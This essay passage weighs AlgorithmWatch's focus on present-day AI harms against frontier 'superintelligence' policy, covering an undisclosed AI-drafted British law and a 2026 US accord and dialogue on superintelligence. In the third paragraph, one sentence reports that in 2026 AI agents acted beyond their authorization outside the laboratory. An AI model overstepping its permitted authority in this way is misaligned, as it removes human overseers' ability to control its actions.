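AlgorithmWatch wants governments to study AI systems where people use them, instead of superintelligence. It develops assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and investigates discrimination, data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. When it examined language models during elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognize regional candidates, a failure that a test designed in California for presidential elections could easily miss.

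In a more recent example, a British official told the journalist Will Dunn that an act of parliament contained text written by a language model, and that officials had decided not to make this public. Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup* that they were amused to read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first to write laws with AI. Citizens can't ask who is responsible for a model's part in a law if they don't know it had one. That is a problem even if a minister read every word before the vote and the text was harmless, and recognizing it doesn't require a forecast about AGI.

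The case for the frontier framing depends on harms that nobody can repair. A regulator can't reverse a war or recall a model that criminals have copied, whereas an ombudsman can restore a wrongly cancelled benefit, however late and inadequately. Governments need years to prepare for irreparable harms because they have to hire testers, agree on methods and get access to models before they know which danger will come first. The incidents of 2026, in which agents acted beyond their authorization outside the laboratory, have strengthened this argument.

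Neither case justifies neglecting the other work. AlgorithmWatch is right that the most capable systems already need rules, and the British officials were right to study loss of control while it was still hypothetical. The dispute matters in practice when a ministry has to choose what to do this year. If it already has a well-staffed institute for testing frontier models but no public record of where its own departments use AI, it would probably do more good by spending the next million pounds on the record.

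### "Superintelligence" in official use

British officials mostly avoided the word "superintelligence" in 2023, but it became part of American diplomacy in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

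Bostrom's 2014 bestseller did much to make the word "superintelligence" known, so he may deserve some credit for its popularity, but this doesn't show that anyone in the White House used his ideas. AI companies had been talking about superhuman systems for years, and OpenAI had offered grants for research on their safety since 2023. A shared word counts only as a resemblance when no cited text or former researcher links it to the Oxford research.

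The accord's external auditor and board committee are ordinary tools of corporate governance, closer to the 2020 report on verifying developers' claims than to the chapter on superintelligence. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most. AlgorithmWatch had warned about combining a grand subject with little accountability, and could reasonably see the accord as an example.

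Bostrom used the prospect of superintelligence to argue for caution and international control. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). The Chinese government called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The two governments plan to hold their next exchange by November.
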